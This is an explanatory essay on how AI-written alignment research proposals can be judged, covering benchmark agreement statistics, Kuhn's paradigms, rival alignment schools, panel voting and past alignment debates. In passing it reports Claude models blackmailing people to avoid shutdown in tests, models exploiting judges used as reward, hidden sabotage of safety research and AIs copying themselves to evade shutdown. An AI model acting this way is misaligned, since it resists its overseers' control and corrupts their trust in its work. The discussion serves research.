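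Unlike adversarial debaters, the partners in these discussions had no assigned sides and no reward for winning, so a researcher who had misread a proposal lost nothing by admitting it. They also didn't have to convince a third person. In one case, a researcher favoured a simple first test of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, and her partner thought it was too obvious. She came to see it as about equal to his favourite, but both kept their original rankings and nobody had to decide who was right. The results therefore don't show whether a debate between AIs would help someone judge a proposal.

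### What 77% and 60% mean

A judge who tossed a coin would match the benchmark's answers 50% of the time. If a judge knows the answer for a fraction k of the pairs and guesses the rest, the expected agreement is

k + (1 − k)/2

On this simple model, 77% agreement means the researchers know the answer to just over half the pairs (k = 0.54). For Fable 5, with 60% agreement, the share is a fifth (k = 0.20). The NeurIPS committees' 77% was less impressive because chance agreement there was much higher.

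Fable 5's result is close to what luck could produce. With 92 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which averaged 52%, and the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% and 48%.

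The human figure is also uncertain and could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs the limit on repeated proposals removed. Four proposals still appear ten times each. Without them, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%, though only 52 pairs remain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model judged alone.

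Some of the models' errors may be fairly easy to fix. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. When two proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 also seemed to give novelty too little weight. Its ratings of which proposal was more novel correlated at 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own preferences. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI-written paper reviews focus less on novelty than expert reviews do.

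### The proposals that the filter removed

The filter doesn't depend on whether other researchers agreed, but it removes most of the contested cases. Of the 285 comparisons researchers made after discussion, they were strongly confident in 58, and only 18 of those also had a gap of two points. To get enough pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which make up 74 of the 92 pairs. The 77% therefore estimates how often researchers agree when at least one of them thinks the choice is clear. When confidence was weak or medium, they agreed no more often than chance.

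The benchmark has few close cases, but a company choosing between its two best proposals needs a judge that can handle them. The benchmark also covers only empirical projects, which people can partly judge by their results a few months later. Nobody has a comparable measurement for research agendas or safety assessments.

Low agreement also makes it hard to tell how good AI-written proposals are. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred the AI's proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise rather than to equal quality. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had also entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's real selection process without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them.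 One came last and the other came 37th out of 74.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models reason about conceptual questions. The index is a joint project of Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It combines three benchmarks, each with a different standard for a good answer.

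| Benchmark | Weight | Task | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | Agreement with expert ratings |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Give probabilities or preferences on related questions | Logical consistency |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers |

LMCA relies on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a model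 from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, and the experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1.

A model's LMCA score, as the research group Epoch AI explains, is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85. With perfect scores on the other two benchmarks, the ceiling for the whole index is

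0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, and scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024. DTBench is nearly solved, with Fable 5 getting 98% right. Epoch AI notes that all of DTBench's scored questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions ask for a model's own attitudes on decision theory and don't count toward the score.

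Opus 5 led this index but was close to chance on TASTE. One likely reason is that a critique's flaws are usually visible in its text, whereas a judge of research proposals has to guess what an experiment will find and how much the result will matter. LMCA also contains many weak critiques, and telling a weak critique from a strong one is easier than ranking two decent proposals.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the same group tested how closely experts agree. Four to six people separately rated critiques from a set of 52, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On a weighted measure of error, their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their last ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views on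 whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained, one about how intuitive an imagined example was.

Rechecking the ratings may explain much of this improvement. Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her ratings in this test before the discussion, and that alone reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. The raters were also a small group of collaborators, and they acknowledge that other people might have disagreed more.

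*ArgBench* (2026) found that judging argument quality was the hardest skill for language models across a broader set of 46 argumentation tasks.

### Agreement without correctness

Agreement would be good evidence of correctness if judges made independent mistakes. Two judges who are each right with probability q would then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. But judges who share a mistaken belief could also agree 77% of the time while being wrong much more often.

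Some evidence shows that experts tend to overrate AI-written ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the scores for effectiveness. The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones beforehand (6.00 to 4.83) and lower afterwards (4.13 to 4.78), though the final difference wasn't statistically significant. An AI that learned from the first set of scores would have learned to write ideas that look better than they are.

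Other tests compare judgments with measured results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a judge sees two ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. *TastyBench* (2025) instead used how quickly papers gather citations. Models predicted this badly too, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

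Proposals can also state in advance what result would prove them wrong, which *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) requires. The researchers compared proposals from four models and got the same ranking of the models in all 10,000 random resamplings of the comparisons. But the ranking comes from judges' opinions of the proposed tests, not from the tests' results.

AI judges can add another source of shared error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares the next step a researcher took in a real session with the step a model would have taken. Claude Opus 4.5's step beat the researcher's 51% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview's beat it 64% of the time. But the judge was also a Claude model, and Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher had gone somewhat off course, according to saanyaojha in *The Capitalist's Conscience*.

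### What each standard can train

Developers can use expert ratings to train an AI to judge work in the experts' place. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with LMCA ratings and a small open model. Of the AI-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the model rated 29% at 0.9 or higher before training and none that high afterwards. A judge like this could screen out a lot of bad work, but its creators expect models to exploit its weaknesses if developers use it as a source of reward.

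Experts' shared mistakes are also a problem. Suppose researchers agree about 100 pairs of proposals but are wrong about 20 of them because they all overestimate the same technique. If models are scored by how often they match the researchers, one that copied them would score 100% despite being wrong about 20 pairs, while one that was right about every pair would score 80%. Training the second model further on the researchers' answers would make it less accurate.

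Measured results don't have this problem, so a judge trained on them could become better than the experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models this way, on pairs of ideas that public leaderboards have ranked. But such results exist only where somebody has run the experiment.

Consistency checks don't require experts or experiments. ACCoRD, for example, checks that a model doesn't assign a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. Training on such checks could remove some reasoning errors, but a model with no information about either question could pass this one by answering 50% to both.

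Baig and colleagues see TASTE mainly as a test for training methods, so its answers must be kept out of the training data. If a judge trained on measured results also came to agree with researchers more often, that would be some evidence that its skill carries over to proposals nobody has tried. If it came to agree with them less often, the score wouldn't show whether the judge had got worse or had learned something the researchers didn't know.

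## What happens when judges hold rival views of the alignment problem?

Two researchers can agree about every fact in a proposal and still score it very differently because they disagree about what alignment research has to achieve. More discussion may not bring them closer to agreement. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described this kind of disagreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and alignment researchers often use his terms.

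### Kuhn's paradigms

In Kuhn's narrower sense, a paradigm is a piece of research that a whole field treats as a model of good work, such as Newton's *Principia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, such a paradigm gives scientists new puzzles, ways to solve them and a standard for judging the solutions. In the broader sense, a paradigm also includes the theories, methods and values that the field shares.

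Scientists with different paradigms can disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Kuhn thought there were no rules for weighing one puzzle against another, so reasonable people could end up on different sides. But he thought the outcome nearly always depends on which approach is better at solving puzzles, and he rejected the idea that politics decides it.

Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. Kuhn gives the example of electricity, where most of these arguments ended in the eighteenth century after researchers came to accept Benjamin Franklin's theory. They could then stop defending their starting points and do more precise experiments. They still disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two, but they concluded that no experiment could settle the question, and both sides kept using Franklin's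 theory.

Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by a group that studies the foundations of agency, defines this as having no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, though Dovetail thinks there is still broad agreement on a cluster of problems. By contrast, most results in complexity theory, the study of how hard computing problems are, belong to a few familiar types. A trained reader knows what each type contributes, whoever wrote the paper.

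The comparison with Kuhn's sciences is imperfect because alignment mainly serves an outside need. Kuhn treated medicine, technology and law as partly separate cases for the same reason. Most alignment researchers want roughly the same outcome and disagree about how to get it. Doctors can settle such disputes by seeing which patients recover. Alignment researchers can do something similar with today's models, but they have to make decisions about a much more capable model before they see how it behaves.

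### Three schools

Wentworth and others who work on the foundations of agency want to understand what agents and concepts are before relying on methods to control them. In his yearly update, *The Plan* (2025), he says the aim is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction". Researchers could then find a suitable concept inside an AI and make it the AI's goal.

Wentworth uses a box of gas to explain the kind of concept he is looking for. Collisions quickly destroy almost all information about how each molecule was moving, so any later observer, human or alien, can predict the gas only from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. He hopes that many other concepts are natural in the same way, so that people and AIs will share them. He also argues that trial and error rarely works well in engineering unless a theory has already narrowed down what to try. MIRI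 did much of the early work in this school, including work on "embedded agency", which asks how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

Leike and much of the large labs' alignment staff belong to the empirical school. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says that research gets much easier once people have a system that works, "even if just barely at first", and a way to measure whether a change is an improvement. He values conceptual insights but thinks they are "always on shaky ground" without theorems or experiments to support them. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that fairly simple changes to training removed almost all of the "agentic misalignment" that Claude models had shown in Anthropic's tests, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He accepts that researchers disagree about whether the school's measures track progress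 on alignment.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center has looked for methods with worst-case guarantees. Researchers in this school propose a training method and then look for any plausible way it could produce a dangerous model. If they find one, the method needs changing, even if the failure seems unlikely. Carlsmith mentions two examples of Christiano's theoretical work, one on getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer, and one on defining when people can defend a model against backdoors.

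These schools overlap. Christiano also helped invent debate, for instance, and Wentworth would like to learn about natural concepts by looking inside trained networks.

### One agenda and three standards

Suppose an AI proposes a year of work to turn the lie detector into a safety test for all future models. Agents would train small models to hide their goals, improve the detector until it catches 99% of their lies, and repeat this with larger models. The three schools would look for different results.

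| School | What it would call progress | What it would not find convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | The detector keeps working on larger models and on tests its designers haven't seen | A theory of deception that nobody can test yet |
| Foundations of agency | An explanation of deception that also applies to AIs built in other ways | A higher score without an understanding of why the detector works |
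| Worst-case theory | An argument that no model the training could produce would fool the detector, or a plausible example of one that would | A 99% score while a plausible way to fool the detector remains |

If the year ended with a 99% score and no theory, the empirical school would probably want to continue, while the other two schools might think the main question was still open. If it ended with a convincing description of a model that could fool any detector of this kind, the worst-case theorists would have learned something important, but an empirical researcher might reasonably ask to see such a model first.

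Leike wrote that the community "largely disagrees" about whether conceptual work is real progress. He added that the best available measure is what other researchers think, which he called "pretty flawed". In the same post, he asked whether it would count if an AI wrote papers on embedded agency that researchers working on that problem considered real progress.

If judges from one school of alignment research approved an AI's work, I think that would be evidence that the AI had learned to do that school's work, but it wouldn't show that the work helps make AI safe. Kuhn notes that astrology was once part of astronomy and survived long after the two separated, and astrologers could presumably still tell a careful horoscope from a careless one.

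The same problem affects the definition of an alignment MVP. Carlsmith wants an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, but people disagree about which existing research is good, so he asks, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?" Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's interview on research brainstorming, but Wentworth's interview might test for something else.

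Carlsmith points out that one can ask the same question about physics, since some people believe the Earth is flat. A standard can still be useful when some people reject it. In alignment, though, the disagreement is among people others in the field regard as experts. The field is young, and they may come to agree. Carlsmith worries that if they still disagreed after vastly more research, some of the people making critical decisions could easily stay wrong.

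### How the choice of judge can decide a debate

When debaters agree on the facts, the judge often still has to decide how relevant a fact is, and she can base that only on her own view of the alignment problem.

Take three experiments in which the lie detector works on three models of increasing size. An empirical judge thinks each result is 5 times as likely if the detector will work on the next model as if it won't. A judge from the foundations school thinks the detector would probably have passed these tests anyway, so she puts the ratio at only 1.1. Both start from even odds and treat the results as independent:

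5³ = 125, which gives 125/126 ≈ 99%

1.1³ ≈ 1.33, which gives 1.33/2.33 ≈ 57%

If the company requires 90% confidence, the proposer wins with the empirical judge and loses with the foundations judge, even though neither judge has made an arithmetic or factual error. The foundations judge would need 51 such experiments to become as confident as the empirical judge is after three.

The debaters can argue about the ratios too. The critic might say that small models are bad at hiding lies, so the detector can easily catch them whether or not it will work on better liars. This is a good argument, and it might persuade the empirical judge to lower her ratio. But she still has to decide whether to lower it to 4 or to 1.5, and the debate offers no further facts to settle that choice.

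Training could make the dependence on the judge worse. If a judge who favors empirical evidence never gives much weight to worst-case objections, a critic trained on that judge's verdicts will gradually stop raising them. A later judge who would have found those objections decisive might then never hear them. Kuhn described something similar in established sciences, where phenomena that don't fit the paradigm are "often not seen at all".

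The judges will probably come from the companies that build the AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes Leike as one of the key people judging whether the technical problems of aligning superintelligence have been solved. He knows the models far better than most outsiders do. But if most of a company's staff hold one view of alignment, its judges will still tend to reach the verdicts that view favors.

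### The dispute over how hard alignment is

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, started one of the clearest recent arguments between these views with *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but says researchers have little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, on a scale of difficulty that runs from the steam engine through Apollo to the P versus NP problem.

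His reason is that people can still understand what today's models do, and the misaligned ones are easy to catch. He worries most about training AIs on long tasks such as running a company, which would reward them for gaining resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he wrote in the post that developers had not yet done much of such training.

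Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that alignment is much easier than expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He also argued that an aligned model can help align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that he left his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

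The two sides gave very different weight to the same evidence. In one experiment, people working with an imperfect AI assistant answered questions better than either the people or the AI alone. Garriga-Alonso thought it had worked "wonderfully" as a test of whether people can supervise stronger AIs. Another commenter thought it mostly showed that people and AIs were good at different things, which would stop helping once AIs were better at nearly everything. This is much like one side giving the result a likelihood ratio of 5 and the other giving it 1.1.

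They also disagreed about how to read a graph of AI progress. The evaluator METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which doubles at a fairly steady rate. If four successive models can do tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gaps between them are 1, 2 and 4 hours, but each gap is one doubling. Hubinger thought the growing gaps in hours would make it harder for each model to oversee the next. Garriga-Alonso thought doublings were the better measure, just as people hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. The graph can't show which unit better predicts how hard oversight will be.

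The widest disagreement began with a side remark by Hubinger. He compared what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want if they could reflect under ideal conditions, and said that choosing between the two would be "a pretty close call". A commenter who argued from MIRI's position said that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to the human.

Hubinger and the commenter who answered "one millionth" were partly talking about different things. Hubinger gave Claude credit because he expected it to defer to a reasonable procedure for working out what humans want. Someone else in the discussion objected that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would then do even better. The "one millionth" estimate was about what Claude's own preferences would lead to. Hubinger said that the answer depends on the details of the set-up. A judge who asked only which estimate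 was more plausible would have been comparing answers to different questions.

Garriga-Alonso listed some of the claims his view depends on, including that values won't drift far from one model to the next, and that a model that seems aligned won't produce false safety research without leaving signs in its reasoning. Hubinger considers hidden sabotage of safety research a serious danger. But Garriga-Alonso wrote that their disagreement couldn't be reduced to just one to five such claims.

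The dispute is still open. *Transformer* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In March, *How hard a problem is alignment* invited rival answers, with categories that went as far as "Shades of Impossible". Yet Leike and Hubinger agree that nobody has tested today's methods on AIs much smarter than people, but they and their critics disagree about how much success with current models should count.

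### Mixed panels

A company could appoint judges from several schools of thought on alignment. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. A mixed panel would restore some of that variety and make it harder for a debater to win by appealing to one school's assumptions.

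When a panel replaces a single judge, the result can still depend on who is chosen. If 70% of the available judges would approve an agenda, a randomly chosen panel of three will approve it by majority vote 78% of the time, and a panel of nine will do so 90% of the time. The larger panel is more predictable only because it more reliably reflects the majority view in the pool.

Whoever picks the panel also has to decide how many seats each school gets. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on Wentworth's kind of agenda. If seats were assigned in proportion to each school's size, the panel would rarely include one of these researchers, but if three schools got equal seats, they would have a third of the votes.

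Averaging the judges' probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The simple average of 99% and 57% is 78%. If the company averages on the scale of log odds instead, it gets

√(125 × 1.33) ≈ 12.9 to 1, or about 93%

With a threshold of 90%, the averaging rule would decide whether the company goes ahead.

The best voting rule probably depends on the decision. For a cheap exploratory project, strong support from one school could be enough, because an unusual idea might turn out to be right. Before deploying a dangerous model, the company could require every school to agree. This protects against one school's blind spot, but it gives a veto to the most sceptical judge, who may never be satisfied. A company in a hurry would then have a strong incentive to leave that judge off the panel.

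### Verdicts that depend on stated assumptions

Judges could instead say what they would conclude if a particular assumption were true. In the lie-detector debate, both judges might agree that the detector has a 95% chance of working if the next model represents lies as earlier ones did, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. They could then work together without settling every dispute, as the electricians did when they disagreed about the number of fluids. The company would also know which assumption to investigate next.

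But the company still needs an overall probability. If the empirical judge thinks the assumption is 90% likely and the foundations judge thinks it is 10% likely, they get

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%

The judges agree on both conditional estimates but are still 60 points apart. This method has made their disagreement much clearer, and an experiment may reduce it. It works less well when people disagree about many things at once, as Garriga-Alonso thought he and Hubinger did. A debater could also propose an assumption that nearly establishes the conclusion by itself, such as "our tests predict real behaviour", and win easily without showing much.

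### Reporting a split

The panel could also report that one judge is 99% confident and the other 57%, and explain why. Averaging the two to 78% would make the disagreement look like mild uncertainty that both judges share. If Kuhn was right that reasonable people can weigh the same puzzles differently, a split verdict may be the most accurate one. Reporting the split would also show an obscure objection to the people deciding on deployment, which could help with Dai's worry that leaders ignore problems they don't understand.

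A split verdict is less useful for training, because training debaters requires a reward. Developers could reward each debater according to its share of the votes, but the AIs would then learn to please whichever school of thought had the most judges. Leaders could also pick whichever side of a split verdict they prefer.

If the judges split the same way on every agenda, the split reflects their own views more than the quality of the work. A company can learn more from the votes if it keeps a record of how each judge has voted. If a judge from the foundations school has rejected 19 lie-detector proposals in a row and then supports the twentieth, her vote is much better evidence for that proposal than another approval from a judge who liked them all.

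## Why have long human debates on alignment strategy rarely ended in agreement?

People have been arguing about alignment strategies for almost twenty years, and a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* called this the closest thing to AIs debating alignment that anyone can observe. Christiano and Wentworth have both seen many of these arguments, so the commenter assumed they have similar views on how hard it is for people to reach agreement. If so, their dispute about verification would mostly be about what changes when the debaters are superhuman. The commenter expected Christiano to concede that the current level of disagreement is a problem, but to argue that better debaters would reduce it enough.

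Another reader found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Someone replied that this disagreement was strong evidence that questions often don't have them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own design might quickly grow from a small project into something more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms that trade with and copy one another, so that no single project would get so far ahead. But he also thought, based on economic history, that the world economy might one day double in months or even weeks, instead of about fifteen years. They disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could get far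 ahead of everyone else. They debated again in person in 2011, and neither changed his mind on that question.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written about a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to rule out such disagreement. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, if rational people start with identical priors (their beliefs before they see any evidence), and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same. The paper adds that identical priors are a doubtful assumption, and that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Hanson reasoned from the growth that followed farming and industry, while Yudkowsky reasoned from a theory of how intelligence works, which had few historical precedents. The theorem doesn't imply that two people with such different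 starting points will come to agree.

### The 2021 MIRI conversations

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of long text chats with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. They disagreed about whether an AI could do enough useful work, including on alignment, before it became dangerous. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, moderated, and he and Ngo wrote running summaries that other people commented on. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Christiano, Rohin Shah and several others joined later. The final discussion, between Shah and Yudkowsky, opened with more summaries of the original debate. MIRI ended the series by inviting questions from readers.

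Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how abruptly AI would transform the world, but they struggled to find a near-term event on which their forecasts differed because they had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

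Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts about a mathematics contest are one of the clearest successes in the record, because both men gave numbers and one of them did better. But the result took almost four years to arrive, and it was only about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. An observer who began evenly split between them should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky's view, or less if the contest bears only partly on the larger dispute.

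### Two hours with Christiano and Alfour

The AI company Conjecture tried a shorter format in 2022. Its *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* describes written conversations of about two hours on a private Slack channel, with a moderator where possible. The aim was to find "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. In December, Christiano talked to Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, who was much more pessimistic about alignment, and Conjecture published the transcript.

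Early on, Christiano predicted that 5–50% of AI investment would go to alignment, and Alfour predicted 1–5%. Christiano doubted that comparing these numbers would help, because he expected Alfour to say "that's not real alignment" about much of the spending.

They then discussed whether AI supervisors could help people evaluate another AI's plans. Alfour imagined supervisors that could judge a plan's effects only one day ahead, and a planning AI that learned to plan years ahead. The planner could propose something whose harm appeared much later, and the supervisors would approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this. He thought that whatever improved the planner should improve the supervisors too, because they would train on the same data. Alfour suggested that an AI learning from many real-world tasks might develop new ways of thinking that its training barely constrained.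 Christiano said this still didn't explain why the supervisors wouldn't benefit, or why the planner would want to harm anyone.

With about half an hour left, they found a crux that both considered important. Alfour feared that even well-aligned AI systems would become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned, much as writing and markets changed what people pursue. Christiano agreed that several standard alignment methods wouldn't help with this. But he compared the concern to people before the invention of writing worrying about how it would change human values. Their descendants would have a long time to deal with the problem, so the best those people could do was leave their descendants in a good position. AI culture might change much faster, but he expected AIs to get better at handling the change just as quickly.

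They decided they had too little time left for this and instead discussed how AI companies would behave. At the end, Christiano suggested leaving the other open questions alone, since many were hard to deal with before they had discussed the main crux. The session found the source of much of the disagreement, but finding it took most of the two hours.

### Forecasters with months to argue

Participants in a tournament on threats to humanity had far more time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability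 forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up on AI in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked together for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers.

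| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

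The gap between the concerned group's and the sceptics' estimates of catastrophe shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but that measure makes the convergence look larger than it was. In odds, the concerned group's estimate was about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end. Many participants also said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates.

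The collaboration did show that both groups expected powerful AI this century and thought it could well turn out badly in the end. They differed most on when this would happen and whether AI would kill nearly everyone.

One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. If independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 to halve it, but the institute doesn't know how independent its questions are. It also points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

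By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's near-term questions had been resolved, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. These underestimates count somewhat against the sceptics, but the institute asks how much accuracy about the 2020s should increase trust in forecasts for 2100.

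### The argument over a book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, restarted many of these arguments. The book compares AI training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use birth control. Training may similarly produce AIs with goals their developers never intended.

Christiano had replied to this comparison in a 2022 essay, which Yudkowsky described as a solid contribution. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy, because breeders watch what they are getting and select for it. If careful people bred humans for friendliness, he expected the results to be friendly throughout the present range of human behaviour, though the process might break down far beyond current human abilities. After the book came out, one critic wrote that this objection would be a huge blow to the book's argument if Christiano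 was right, and complained that they still didn't know MIRI's answer.

The debate about the book took place in reviews, essays and comment threads, without a moderator or an end date. Authors could choose which objections to answer, so an important objection could go unanswered for years. The later exchange between Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso was more direct, but it didn't end in agreement either.

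### Why so few people changed their minds

Misunderstanding explains some of the failure to agree, especially in short conversations. Christiano told Alfour several times that he didn't fully understand his position. Misunderstanding explains much less of the forecasters' disagreement, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Their summaries still had some omissions. For example, the concerned group began its own summary with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and a commenter on the collaboration noticed that the sceptics' summary of the group's argument left this claim out.

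People may also use the same words for different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. Someone could reasonably put the chance that a star *will* come up at 1/6, but a star *could* come up on four of the six sides. Two people who estimate "the risk from AI" may differ in this way. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, separates disagreements about definitions from those about facts, causes and morals. But definitions can't be the main reason the forecasters disagreed, because they answered the same written questions and still ended up at 0.12% and 20%.

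Reputation probably matters too. Conjecture hoped that public statements would act as small commitments and keep people honest, but commitments also make it more embarrassing to change one's mind. Some people did not take part publicly at all. OpenAI strongly advised one of its researchers not to publish a discussion that had already taken place, and people at Anthropic declined to participate because the company was strict about public communication. A DeepMind researcher who took part said DeepMind hadn't discouraged him from speaking. Anthropic's staff have since become more open. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, is adapted from a document Hubinger wrote for colleagues.

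Karger and colleagues suspect that disagreement also persists because people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when accurate feedback is too distant to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. However, superforecasters hardly changed their minds either, though they had much less of their careers invested in AI risk than the experts did.

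Different background assumptions explain more of the forecasters' disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One commenter thought this second difference might come from the positions people were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Kuhn's account of rival schools suggests similar behaviour, but people can also apply the label "different assumptions" to any disagreement that argument fails to resolve.

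These assumptions persist partly because the decisive evidence comes late. In other sciences, opponents can often run an experiment, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Even so, when *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had done this, only about 34% reported a change in beliefs, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some said the work had shown when each side's intuition held, which is progress even if nobody switches sides. People who disagreed in 2023 about a forecast for 2100 had no experiment that could show them this.

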